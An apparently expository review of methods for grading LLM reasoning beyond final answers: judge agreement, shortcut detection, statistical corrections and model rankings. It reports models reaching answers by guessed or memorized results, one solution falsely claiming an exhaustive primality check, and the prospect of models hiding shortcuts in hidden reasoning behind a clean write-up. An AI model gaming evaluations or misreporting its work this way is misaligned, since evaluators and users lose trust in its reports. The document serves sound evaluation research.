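Fifteen engineering experts labelled 300 responses step by step, and their agreement on steps had a kappa of 0.781. Against their labels, milestone matching achieved an F1 of 0.926, or 0.958 with the judge's help. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of findings that are right, and its maximum is 1.) The error checks did much worse, together finding only 36% of the flawed steps inside correct answers. The arithmetic check's flags were usually right, with 171 real errors among the 189 flags that an expert could decide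 on. The judge's flags inside correct answers were right in only 7 of 15 cases.

Of those 178 flawed steps, 175 were calculation slips, so the figure of 0.36 is weak evidence about conceptual errors. To test how well such errors are detected, Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules or formulas in sound responses without changing any numbers. The automatic checks caught none of them, and none of the four LLM judges labelled more than about a third as errors.

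The flag rates are also hard to compare between models, because a model that writes out more of its working has more chances to be flagged. The arithmetic check could parse 10.2 calculations per response from Qwen3-235B and 2.8 from Kimi K3.

### Marking with a rubric

A rubric assigns points to particular parts of a solution. For example, the rubric for a 2025 US mathematical olympiad problem about the digits of a number gives a point for an expression for each digit. The judge reads the problem, the submitted proof, a reference solution and the rubric, then returns a grade from 0 to 7. The grade measures how much of the required argument is present and correct, so an otherwise good proof with one false step can still earn most of the points.

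Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested LLM judges on 48 solutions to six olympiad problems. They made the solutions by adding errors to correct proofs, choosing each error to lose particular points under the marking scheme. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement. It penalizes the square of the difference between two grades, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

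Two human experts agreed with a kappa of 0.76. They gave identical grades to 58% of the solutions and came within one point on 85%. None of the 14 LLM judges reached 0.70, a level that research on automated marking treats as acceptable. Without the reference solution and the marking scheme, the highest kappa for an LLM judge was 0.53.

Taking the most common of 16 grades raised agreement by only about 5% over a single grade. Repeated grading cannot remove a consistent bias, and some of the biases were large. With one grading prompt, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.15 points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.62 too few. A more elaborate procedure, in which the LLM argues for each possible grade and then repeatedly rates how fair these arguments are, did better for some models. It raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63.

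Stronger models may well exceed 0.70. But the test has only six problems, all with planted errors, so a judge that does well on it would still need to be checked on errors that models make on their own.

### Looking for shortcuts

Ren and colleagues count a correct solution as a shortcut if, at an essential step, it replaces the ability that the item is meant to test with a method that experts would not accept in its place. They decide each case through three questions:

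1. Does the suspect method replace a step that the item is meant to test? Guessing an incidental value does not count.
2. Does it bypass the tested ability, or is it another legitimate way of using it?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Two of their chemistry examples show that whether testing a candidate answer is a shortcut depends heavily on the order of the steps. In the first, a model takes a shortcut when asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalls thallium sulfate, checks that the percentage fits and stops. It never calculates the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. In the second, a model takes no shortcut. It first derives an equation from the data, then tries iron, checks every condition and uses the equation to exclude other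 metals.

The judge receives the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. It describes the essential steps, gives a verdict, names the type of shortcut and quotes its evidence. The final version is a panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, which decides by majority. No model judges its own solutions, which are rejected only if both other models object.

Ren and colleagues had specialists with PhDs label 300 solutions to hard problems, and the panel agreed with the specialists on 75.4%. That is only 10.6 points more than a judge that never objected would have scored, since the specialists found shortcuts in just 35.2% of the solutions and such a judge would have agreed with them on the other 64.8%. The panel caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts (a recall of 61.2%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 sound solutions (16.8%). These counts leave out seven of the 300 solutions.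 Recall was 76% in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry, where spotting a shortcut often means working out the properties of the compounds that the model ignored.

LLM judges also tend to accept a solution's claims about its own work without checking them. One model's solution included a false claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. An early version of the judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. Common false alarms included mistaking honest errors for fabrication and complete case analyses for brute-force search.

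Using several judges does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Gemini and Claude agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81, but each agreed with the experts at only about 0.53. However, only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have reached the same verdict.

### How judge errors distort a rate

A judge with these error rates misstates how common shortcuts are, and the size and direction of the error depend on the true rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions contain shortcuts. The panel would catch about 61 of them and wrongly flag about 151 of the 900 sound ones. It would flag about 212 in all, or 21%, when the true rate is 10%.

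In general, the flag rate is recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. The table applies it with the panel's recall of 61.2% and false-alarm rate of 16.8%.

| Share of solutions flagged | Implied share with shortcuts |
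|---|---|
| 12.3% | −10% (impossible) |
| 20% | 7% |
| 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 32.4% | 35% |
| 40% | 52% |

The panel flagged 32.4% of the expert-labelled sample, and the formula converts this to about 35%, the experts' own figure. The match is guaranteed because the error rates come from the same sample. The other rows show that the panel's missed shortcuts outnumber its false flags when the flag rate is above about 30%, and the reverse is true below that.

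### Are the published shortcut rates lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues conclude that all their reported shortcut rates are lower bounds, because the panel missed 40 shortcuts and raised only 32 false alarms. But the balance between misses and false alarms depends on how common shortcuts were in the sample. If the same error rates held everywhere, the claim would be true only for flag rates above 30%, and several of the published rates are lower. For Kimi K3, the panel flagged 12.3% of solutions, and correcting that rate for the panel's errors gives a negative number.

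The panel's error rates do not carry over to easy textbook problems. It flagged only 2.2% of solutions there, which is below both the recall and the false-alarm rate measured elsewhere. This would be impossible if those rates still applied, because a flag rate is a weighted average of the two. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate on these problems was only about 2%.

One reason for the mismatch is how the researchers drew the sample. Shortcuts are rare, so an earlier version of the judge sorted the solutions, and the experts then labelled 107 that it had flagged and 193 that it had not. Flagged solutions made up 36% of the sample, but only about 13% to 31% of the same models' solutions in the full collection, depending on the subject. The sample contains too many solutions that an LLM is likely to flag, whether or not they are sound. This probably exaggerates both the panel's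 recall and its false-alarm rate.

An appendix by Ren and colleagues uses a correction better suited to this kind of sample. The experts found shortcuts in 62.6% of the solutions that the earlier judge had flagged and in 20.7% of those it had passed. These shares don't depend on how many solutions from each group the researchers chose to label. For a flag rate of 20%, they imply a true rate of 0.2 × 62.6% + 0.8 × 20.7%, or about 29%. The first formula gave 7% for the same flag rate, though it used the later panel's error rates. In physics, the appendix's correction raises the estimate from about 13% to 22%, and it also raises the estimates for mathematics and chemistry.

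This is decent evidence that, on hard problems, the rates are too low for the three models whose solutions the experts read. It doesn't extend to easy problems, where the second correction would put the true rate at 22% only because it assumes that a fifth of all unflagged solutions contain shortcuts.

All 300 labelled solutions came from the three models on the panel, so two judges voted on each one and both had to object for it to be flagged. For the other eight models, all three judges vote and two objections are enough, which can only produce more flags. The panel's error rates for those models are unknown, so "lower bound" is too strong a description of their results.

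### Comparing models with an imperfect judge

The denominator of the correction, recall minus the false-alarm rate, measures how well the judge separates bad solutions from good ones. For the shortcut panel it is 0.44, so a one-point error in the flag rate becomes a 2.25-point error in the corrected rate. If the panel flags 30% of 200 solutions, the standard error is 3.2 points for the flag rate and 7.3 points for the corrected rate, before allowing for uncertainty in the panel's error rates.

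*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. The judges in the study decided whether answers were correct, but the algebra is the same for verdicts on reasoning. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

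This happened because the judge separated right from wrong answers much better for Qwen (0.38) than for Gemma (0.09). Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead.

Another estimator, PPI++, starts from the share of correct answers in a hand-labelled sample of each model's responses. It then adjusts that share by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all responses and its pass rate on the labelled ones. When the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks and the estimate relies more on the hand labels. In the biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but the estimated lead of 14.9 points was still too large.

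Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the conclusion when the rates differ. Few studies of reasoning do this. Ren and colleagues, for example, break the panel's recall down by subject but not by model.

### Showing the judge the reference answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested how giving their eight LLM judges the reference answer affected their scoring of reasoning. The judges had to find the first false step in a solution, with and without an answer labelled "known correct". The prompt warned them that a solution could reach the correct answer and still contain an error. In a second experiment, seven of the judges received false reference answers. The table shows how the share of flagged solutions changed, in percentage points.

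| Solutions | What the judge received | Change in share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, faulty reasoning | True answer instead of none | +29.9 |
| Right answer, faulty reasoning | True answer instead of none | −8.3 |
| Wrong answer, faulty reasoning | The solution's own wrong answer instead of the true one | −65.9 |
| Right answer, sound reasoning | Another model's wrong answer instead of the true one | +58.0 |

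Giving the judge the true answer helped a great deal when the solution's conclusion was wrong, because the mismatch proved there was an error somewhere. When the conclusion was right, the match didn't show whether the working was sound, so the judge still had to check it. The fall of 8.3 points is based on only 24 solutions, and its 95% interval runs from −19.6 to +3.0, so the answer may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

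Tests with false reference answers showed that the judges relied heavily on comparing the solution's final answer with the reference. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact first error without a reference answer. When the solution's own wrong answer was then presented as correct, the judge passed the solution in 98 of those cases. Strong judges were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of faulty solutions when given no reference answer, but only 19.2% when given the false one. In the opposite test, judges saw a sound solution with a false reference answer that contradicted it. They usually blamed a step in the middle of the derivation, apparently inventing a mistake to explain the mismatch.

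If a model reproduces a wrong reference answer, it gets credit for the answer, and a judge who can see the reference answer is likely to approve the reasoning as well.

It also means that a judge can score well overall without reading the reasoning. A rule that flags a solution whenever its answer differs from the reference would score 0.888 on these solutions for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions caught and the share of sound ones passed. The eight judges averaged 0.796 when given the reference answer. Yet the rule would miss every error behind a correct answer, and these are the errors that answer-only scoring cannot catch. A fair test of a reasoning judge hides the reference answer and reports results separately for solutions with right and wrong answers.

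A full reference solution helps differently, by showing what the steps should look like. In the olympiad test by Ospanov and colleagues, the reference solution and marking scheme together raised the average kappa by 0.06. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with them, apparently because they could not follow the reference proof.

### When fluent reasoning sways the judge

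Seeing the reasoning can also make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked LLM judges whether answers were correct, first showing them only the answer and then the reasoning as well. Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of one set of factual questions correctly. When it judged its own answers, it accepted about half of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 86% with it.

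Stronger judges made better use of the same reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 29% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 8% with it, but its rejections of correct answers rose from 2.2% to 10.2% of all cases. Even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model than Qwen3-8B, so a judge's skill matters relative to that of the model that wrote the reasoning.

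To separate style from content, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which broke its flow. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, though false facts had a larger effect. Judges thus respond to accuracy, but they also mark down true reasoning that reads badly. A benchmark that scores reasoning with an LLM judge may therefore reward models for writing well. Benchmark developers could test this by having the judge grade some solutions twice, the second time with irrelevant true sentences added, and counting the verdicts that change.

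### What the graders cannot read

The text these five methods grade, like any written trace, may not be what produced the answer. Many models now reason at length before writing that text. A model could find the thallium salt by trying compounds in its hidden reasoning and then write out a proper derivation, which the shortcut panel would rightly pass as an argument. Pressure to avoid shortcuts may encourage this. When Ren and colleagues instructed models to derive their answers properly, they also gave the models the option of saying they could not, because models without that option might hide the shortcut.

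Graders often cannot score a model's hidden reasoning, because some providers return only a summary of it and others return nothing. Schmitt and colleagues could quote from GPT-5's reasoning on the graph problem, but the interface for Grok-4 did not supply even a summary. Gull and colleagues check only the response and ignore any separate reasoning text. This is safer for comparing models, because a grader who read one model's full reasoning and another's summary would partly be comparing how much the providers disclose.

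## How often correct answers rest on unsound reasoning

Published estimates of how often a correct answer rests on unsound reasoning range from about 1% to about 50%. The highest comes from *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two open models from early 2025, on 146 olympiad-style problems. The models got 117 right, but mathematics graduate students found the reasoning sound in only 58 of those cases, or 49.6%. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure for 14 models on ReasoningMath-Plus, a set of 150 puzzle-like problems. The table compares both with two studies from the previous sections.

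| Study | Correct answers examined | Unsound share | What counted as unsound | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 117, olympiad mathematics | 50.4% | Any error or logical gap | Graduate students |
| Ren and colleagues | About 1,250, competitions and Humanity's Last Exam | About 19% | A shortcut at an essential step | Panel of three LLMs |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154, physics from Humanity's Last Exam | 15.6% | Any false statement | Physicists and LLMs, then the lead author |
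| Yeadon and colleagues | The same 154 | 1.3% | No valid argument for the answer | The same |
| Zheng and colleagues | 996, puzzle-like mathematics | 6.6% | A reasoning score of 3 or less out of 10 | One LLM |

The 19% is an average over the eleven models that Ren and colleagues tested. On average, the models got 35.4% of the problems right, and 28.6% right without a shortcut, so shortcuts account for about a fifth of the correct answers. The share ranges from 8.2% to 44.1% across models. All of these figures are subject to the judging errors described in the previous section.

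Chance cannot explain the spread. Even with only 117 answers, the 95% interval for the share whose reasoning Guo and colleagues judged unsound runs from about 41% to 59%.

### Harmless slips and missing proofs

The two rows for Yeadon and colleagues differ by a factor of twelve, although they describe the same solutions. Of the 24 correct answers with an error, eight had the error in an abandoned line of thought or in a step that the model later corrected. Seven contained a false side remark, and seven contained a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the result. Only two were left without a valid argument because of the error.

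In one of those two, the question asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the instrument's sound, and whether the frequency of a vibration goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the vibration's amplitude falls. The frequency also falls, so the answer was right. The other question asked how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of the values were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still correct.

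The 1.3% figure probably underestimates the share of unsupported answers, because omitted proofs did not count as errors. Yeadon and colleagues also knew the reference answers when they settled the labels, and they acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors behind correct answers easier to miss.

Guo and colleagues, by contrast, counted solutions with gaps as unsound. Each step had to follow from the problem and the steps before it, as examiners require in olympiad proofs, so a solution that tested a few cases and then asserted a general result failed. On these problems the models had to give a detailed solution as well as the answer, but not a formal proof, so some of the 59 failures may be incomplete write-ups of good reasoning.

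The low scores in the study by Zheng and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their grader, Gemini 3 Pro, marks each step valid or invalid, and a solution starts with ten times its share of valid steps. It then loses up to three points if it is longer or shorter than the reference solution, and up to five for an early first error. Suppose the reference solution has five steps and a model writes ten, with a harmless slip in the first. The model's solution starts with 9 points, loses 3 for length and 5 for the early error, and ends with 1. An unsound solution of the right length whose only error comes late could easily score above 3. The true share of unsound reasoning could therefore be higher or lower than 6.6%.

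Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the flaws behind a small model's correct answers into six types:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for all n | 21 |
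| "Miracle step" | The right value appears after unrelated or invalid steps | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Taking a triangle to be equilateral, which happens to be the case needed | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Most people would call the cancelled sixes unsound, but many would forgive the unchecked division, which is in the largest group. The rate of unsound reasoning a study reports therefore depends heavily on how its graders treat such cases.

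Checking for false steps and checking for shortcuts also flag different solutions. Ren and colleagues tested a checker that looks only for false steps on 226 solutions with correct answers, of which 109 used shortcuts and 117 did not. It flagged 53.0% of the solutions without shortcuts, because of local slips, and found no errors in 14.7% of those with shortcuts.

### Harder problems and weaker models

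Shortcuts become much more common as problems get harder. Ren and colleagues found them in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These percentages cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so the rate among correct answers may differ.

The increase is also partly due to a change in which models were tested. Only strong models were given the easy problems, while weaker models such as GPT-4.1 were also given the harder ones. Ren and colleagues describe the two higher figures as averages over all eleven models, but they match only the six tested first, whose shortcut rates average 33.2%, compared with 28.6% for all eleven. With only the strongest model from each family, the rate still rises steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

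The olympiad results show the same pattern. Guo and colleagues found sound reasoning behind 53.8% of the correct answers to problems from a Chinese preliminary contest and 57.7% of those from an online collection of high-school olympiad problems. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems rested on sound reasoning. With so few answers, the true share could be as high as about 25%, but it is clearly lower than for the easier contests.

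Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a model can properly derive the answer to a share s of the items, and on the rest it guesses correctly with probability g. The unsound share of its correct answers is then

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g).

| Items the model can derive | Unsound share if 5% of guesses succeed | Unsound share if 25% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 10% | 37% |
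| 5% | 49% | 83% |

The model guesses equally well in every row of a column. The unsound share rises because the model derives fewer answers and guesses on more items. The same happens with a weak model on moderate problems as with a strong model on very hard ones. A rate measured on one benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to an easier or harder one.

Ren and colleagues found that weaker models took shortcuts more often when they could not solve a problem properly, but stronger models' shortcuts were more likely to succeed. GPT-4.1's shortcuts gave the right answer only 7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7's were right slightly more often than its other solutions. A strong model can therefore take few shortcuts and still gain noticeably from them.

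Newer models usually take fewer shortcuts, but not always. On a shared set of problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. The 2025 figures from Guo and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to current models.

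Leading models from 2025 also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. When four stronger models answered these questions, the share of correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning ranged from 14% for GPT-5 to 48% for o4-mini. The researchers selected the questions to provoke such flaws, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary benchmarks.

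### When the answer nearly settles the matter

In the expert study for the EngTrace engineering benchmark, answer correctness predicted almost perfectly whether experts would judge the reasoning sound. Gull and colleagues report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.974. This is the probability that a randomly chosen sound response ranks above a randomly chosen unsound one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

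If the predictor is simply whether the answer is right, the formula becomes

AUROC = (1 + a − b)/2,

where a is the share of sound responses with a right answer, and b is the share of unsound responses with one. A value of 0.974 requires a gap of about 95 points between the two, such as 98% and 3%. (The experts also allowed partly correct answers, so this is an approximation.)

The same formula gives 0.89 for the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, where all 130 sound solutions had right answers, but so did 24 of the 107 with errors. It gives only 0.66 for the olympiad study by Guo and colleagues, where all 58 sound solutions had right answers, but so did 59 of the 88 unsound ones. In the olympiad study, all of the wrong answers came from unsound reasoning, as did about half of the right ones.

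Lucky answers are unlikely on EngTrace because a typical problem supplies the data and requires a chain of calculations ending in a number with several digits. A wrong formula rarely leads to the right number. The experts also seem to have forgiven the calculation slips they marked in responses with correct answers. Those responses would have counted as unsound if any false statement were disqualifying.

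The 300 responses answer only 60 problems, drawn from 15 templates. The same experts judged both the answer and the reasoning, so a correct answer may have made them more lenient about the reasoning. Still, for calculation problems like these, checking the reasoning of every correct response would rarely change the verdict.

### Should a valid search count against a model?

One of the shortcuts described by Ren and colleagues shows how much can depend on the purpose of an item. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model solved it as follows:

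1. It took the sixth root of N, which is about 200,162.3. The six primes must lie around this value, because if all of them were smaller or all were larger, their product could not equal N.
2. It tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 to see which were prime. There are only 35 of them.
3. It multiplied runs of six primes until one product equalled N.

Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the search replaces "the intended number-theoretic derivation". They add that the model only checked that its candidate matched the given product. But for this problem, a match is enough to prove the answer, provided the arithmetic and primality tests are correct. Every whole number has only one factorization into primes, so if six primes multiply to N, no other six can.

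It also seems to meet their own standard for legitimate candidate testing, which requires an accepted method and a conclusive check. The only possible objection is that the item was supposed to test some other method, and they do not say which one in their account of the case. Many mathematicians with a computer would estimate where the primes lie and then check a short list.

A search like this should earn full credit if the score is meant to show whether a model can justify its answers. Withholding credit is arguably fair when an exam tests a particular technique, since a student who avoids the technique has not shown that they can use it. But then the problem should ask for the technique, so that the model does not lose marks for failing to follow an instruction it was never given.

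Other shortcuts in the same study are much more clearly unsound. One model had to find the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It gave a formula as a known result, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, which does not prove it, and inserted 1,038. Another model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. Its derivation stalled, and it gave the curve as a parabola from memory ("I've seen this"), then added two lines of justification.

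Valid searches probably account for only a small part of the shortcut rates. Numerical search and enumeration together made up 16% of the shortcuts in mathematics, so excusing every search would lower the mathematics rate by about a sixth. Guessed formulas made up 44% of the shortcuts and guessed answers 25%. The estimate is rough because experts and an earlier version of the judge agreed on a shortcut's type only 48% of the time when both found one.

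### Items that resist shortcuts

How often models take shortcuts on a benchmark depends on more than its difficulty. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a set of hard physics problems, and in 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that the form of the answer matters. A model can try whole numbers or compound names until one fits, but it can't easily do this with a formula in several variables.

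The comparison also mixes physics with mathematics. Within Humanity's Last Exam, the rate is about 27% for physics and 41% for mathematics, so more than half of the gap between PHYBench and the mathematics questions could come from the subject rather than the form of the answer. Ren and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

Multiple choice is the easiest format to guess in. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* tested 21 models on GPQA's science questions and 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. The models' scores fell by 10 to 45 percentage points when they also had to give good reasoning. Some of that drop reflects a stricter task, because the models had to justify their verdict on every option. A model could know why the right option was right and still lose credit for poorly explaining why another was wrong.

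A model may recall the answer even to an open-ended question. Mang and colleagues had their small model answer competition problems without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems. On AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. The model did about as well on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas, intervals or functions.

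The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems where the model's written solution contained a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems where the solution was flawed in other ways. This suggests that the model sometimes already had the answer and wrote it down when its derivation failed. Mang and colleagues think it had memorized many answers in training, but they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. If they are right, complicated answers make it harder to find answers by searching but do little to prevent recall of memorized ones. Only new problems would help with memorization.

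Problem templates are one way to produce new problems cheaply. Gull and colleagues generated 15 versions of each EngTrace problem with different numbers. The share of templates that a model solved in all 15 versions ranged from 31% to 90% across models. Requiring correct answers on several versions makes passing by luck unlikely, since a guess that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed on three independent versions only 0.8% of the time. But a model can still pass every version by recalling a formula without deriving it, and it can fail a template through a single arithmetic slip. The stricter score is therefore better evidence of reliability than of sound reasoning.

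Benchmark makers can also change the question so that the shortcut fails. In the thallium problem from the previous section, the model recalled one compound and checked a single percentage. If the problem asked for the percentages of all plausible compounds, the model would have to do the calculation it skipped. Ren and colleagues mention earlier work that altered problems to defeat brute-force search.

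### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Keeping the items and changing the instructions takes less work. Ren and colleagues tested four additions to the prompt with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam. Each addition let the model decline if it could not produce a rigorous solution. The table gives percentages of 1,008 responses, and its middle column is the derivation-adjusted accuracy.

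| Added instruction | Right answer | Right without a shortcut | Right with a shortcut | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 34.7 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Avoid the listed shortcuts | 38.3 | 34.8 | 3.5 | 13.2 |
| Prove that no other answer is possible | 37.6 | 34.1 | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| Derive the answer, or search only if that is the intended method | 39.8 | 35.1 | 4.7 | 13.1 |
| Name the method first, then mark each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3 | 31.3 | 2.0 | 22.5 |

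Under the strictest instruction (last row), accuracy fell by 8.2 points and derivation-adjusted accuracy by 3.4. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost score had come from shortcuts rather than real ability. Their figures support this by a modest margin, since 4.8 of the 8.2 points were shortcut answers. The other 3.4 were answers the models had previously derived properly, about a tenth of their sound solutions.

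The loss was greatest in physics, where the models had gained little from shortcuts. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy there fell from 28.1% to 21.2%, and derivation-adjusted accuracy fell almost as much, from 26.7% to 20.9%. The models apparently declined to answer problems they could have solved.

On competition problems, some instructions had the opposite effect. When the models had to prove that no other answer was possible, their derivation-adjusted accuracy in mathematics rose from 51.9% to 56.2%. So models sometimes take a shortcut even when they can derive the answer. In chemistry, another instruction raised the rate from 52.4% to 64.3%, but this was only five more sound solutions out of 42 responses.

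Some of the fall in shortcuts may also come from models presenting the same reasoning more carefully. The researchers based the instructions and the judge on the same expert labels, so the instructions describe fairly precisely what the judge will flag.

The instruction that permitted legitimate searches looks like the best of the four for a benchmark that scores only final answers. It removed about a third of the correct answers that had relied on shortcuts, without reducing the number of sound solutions overall. It would also have made clear whether the search by the model with the six primes was acceptable, or at least that the model needed to explain why the search was complete.

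## Testing whether answer-only scores separate models as well

Evaluators can test whether answer-only scoring is good enough for their own benchmark. They grade the same responses once on the answer alone and once on the reasoning, then check whether both sets of scores rank the models the same way and separate the same number of them.

1. Collect the responses once and use them for both scores. With separate runs, ordinary variation between attempts would look like disagreement between the scores.
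2. Give each response one mark for a right answer and another for a right answer with sound reasoning. Hide the reference answer and the model's name from whoever grades the reasoning.
3. Rank the models by each score and calculate Kendall's tau, first for all the models and then for the few at the top that someone might choose between.
4. For each pair of models and each score, subtract one model's mark from the other's on every item, and divide the average difference by its standard error. Count the pairs that each score separates.
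5. Look for pairs that both scores separate, but in opposite directions.

Pairs like those in step 5 are the strongest evidence against answer-only scoring. If neither score separates two models, a swap in their order is much weaker evidence, because a new sample of items could swap them again under the same score.

Some pairs will also pass the test by chance. Eleven models make 55 pairs, and if all eleven were equally good, a threshold of 1.96 standard errors would separate two or three pairs on average. Holm's method corrects for this. The evaluator sorts the pairs by p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/55, the next below 0.05/54, and so on until one fails.

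Gull and colleagues combine Holm's method with a test that needs no formula for the standard error. For each of EngTrace's 150 problem templates, they take the difference between two models' average scores. If the models were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. They therefore flip the signs at random many times and count how often the overall difference is at least as large as the observed one.

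### When the stricter score changes the order

Let A be a model's accuracy and h the unsound share of its correct answers. A score that credits only correct answers with sound reasoning is then A(1 − h). Suppose model i has the higher accuracy. It falls behind model j when Aᵢ(1 − hᵢ) < Aⱼ(1 − hⱼ), which rearranges to

Aᵢ/Aⱼ < (1 − hⱼ)/(1 − hᵢ).

The left side is i's relative lead on answers, and the right side compares the shares of the two models' correct answers that are sound. If 20% of i's correct answers and 10% of j's are unsound, the right side is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Model i then needs a relative lead of more than 12.5% to stay ahead. If j's accuracy is 40%, an accuracy of 46% is enough for i, but 44% is not.

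The order depends on how the unsound shares differ between models. If half of every model's correct answers were unsound, the right side would be 1 for every pair, and both scores would give the same ranking. When accuracies are near 100%, even a modest difference in soundness can decide the order. With the shares above and an accuracy of 90% for model j, model i would need an accuracy above 101% to stay ahead, which is impossible.

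The condition assumes that a wrong answer scores zero. Scoring that also gives credit for a good derivation with an error in its last line can change the order of the models in other ways.

### Eleven models on hard problems

Ren and colleagues published both scores for eleven models in August 2026. All figures in the table are percentages except the ranks.

| Model | Accuracy | Unsound share of correct answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Rank before and after |
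|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 | 1 → 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 | 2 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.8 | 37.5 | 4 → 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 | 5 → 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 | 6 → 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 19.5 | 30.1 | 7 → 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 | 8 → 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 9 → 9 |
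| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 11.0 | 10 → 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 | 11 → 11 |

Of the 55 pairs, 50 keep their order and five swap, so tau is (50 − 5)/55, or 0.82. All five swaps are among the top five models, which form ten pairs. With half of those pairs swapped, tau among the top five is 0, so their order by accuracy does not predict their order after the adjustment.

GPT-5.5's accuracy is 1.03 times Kimi K3's, but it would have to be 0.89/0.79, or 1.13 times, as high to make up for GPT-5.5's larger unsound share, so GPT-5.5 falls behind when reasoning is scored. Against Qwen3.7-Max, the required ratio is 1.04 and the actual ratio is 1.05, so GPT-5.5 stays just ahead. GPT-4.1 has by far the largest unsound share, but its rank does not change because it was already last.

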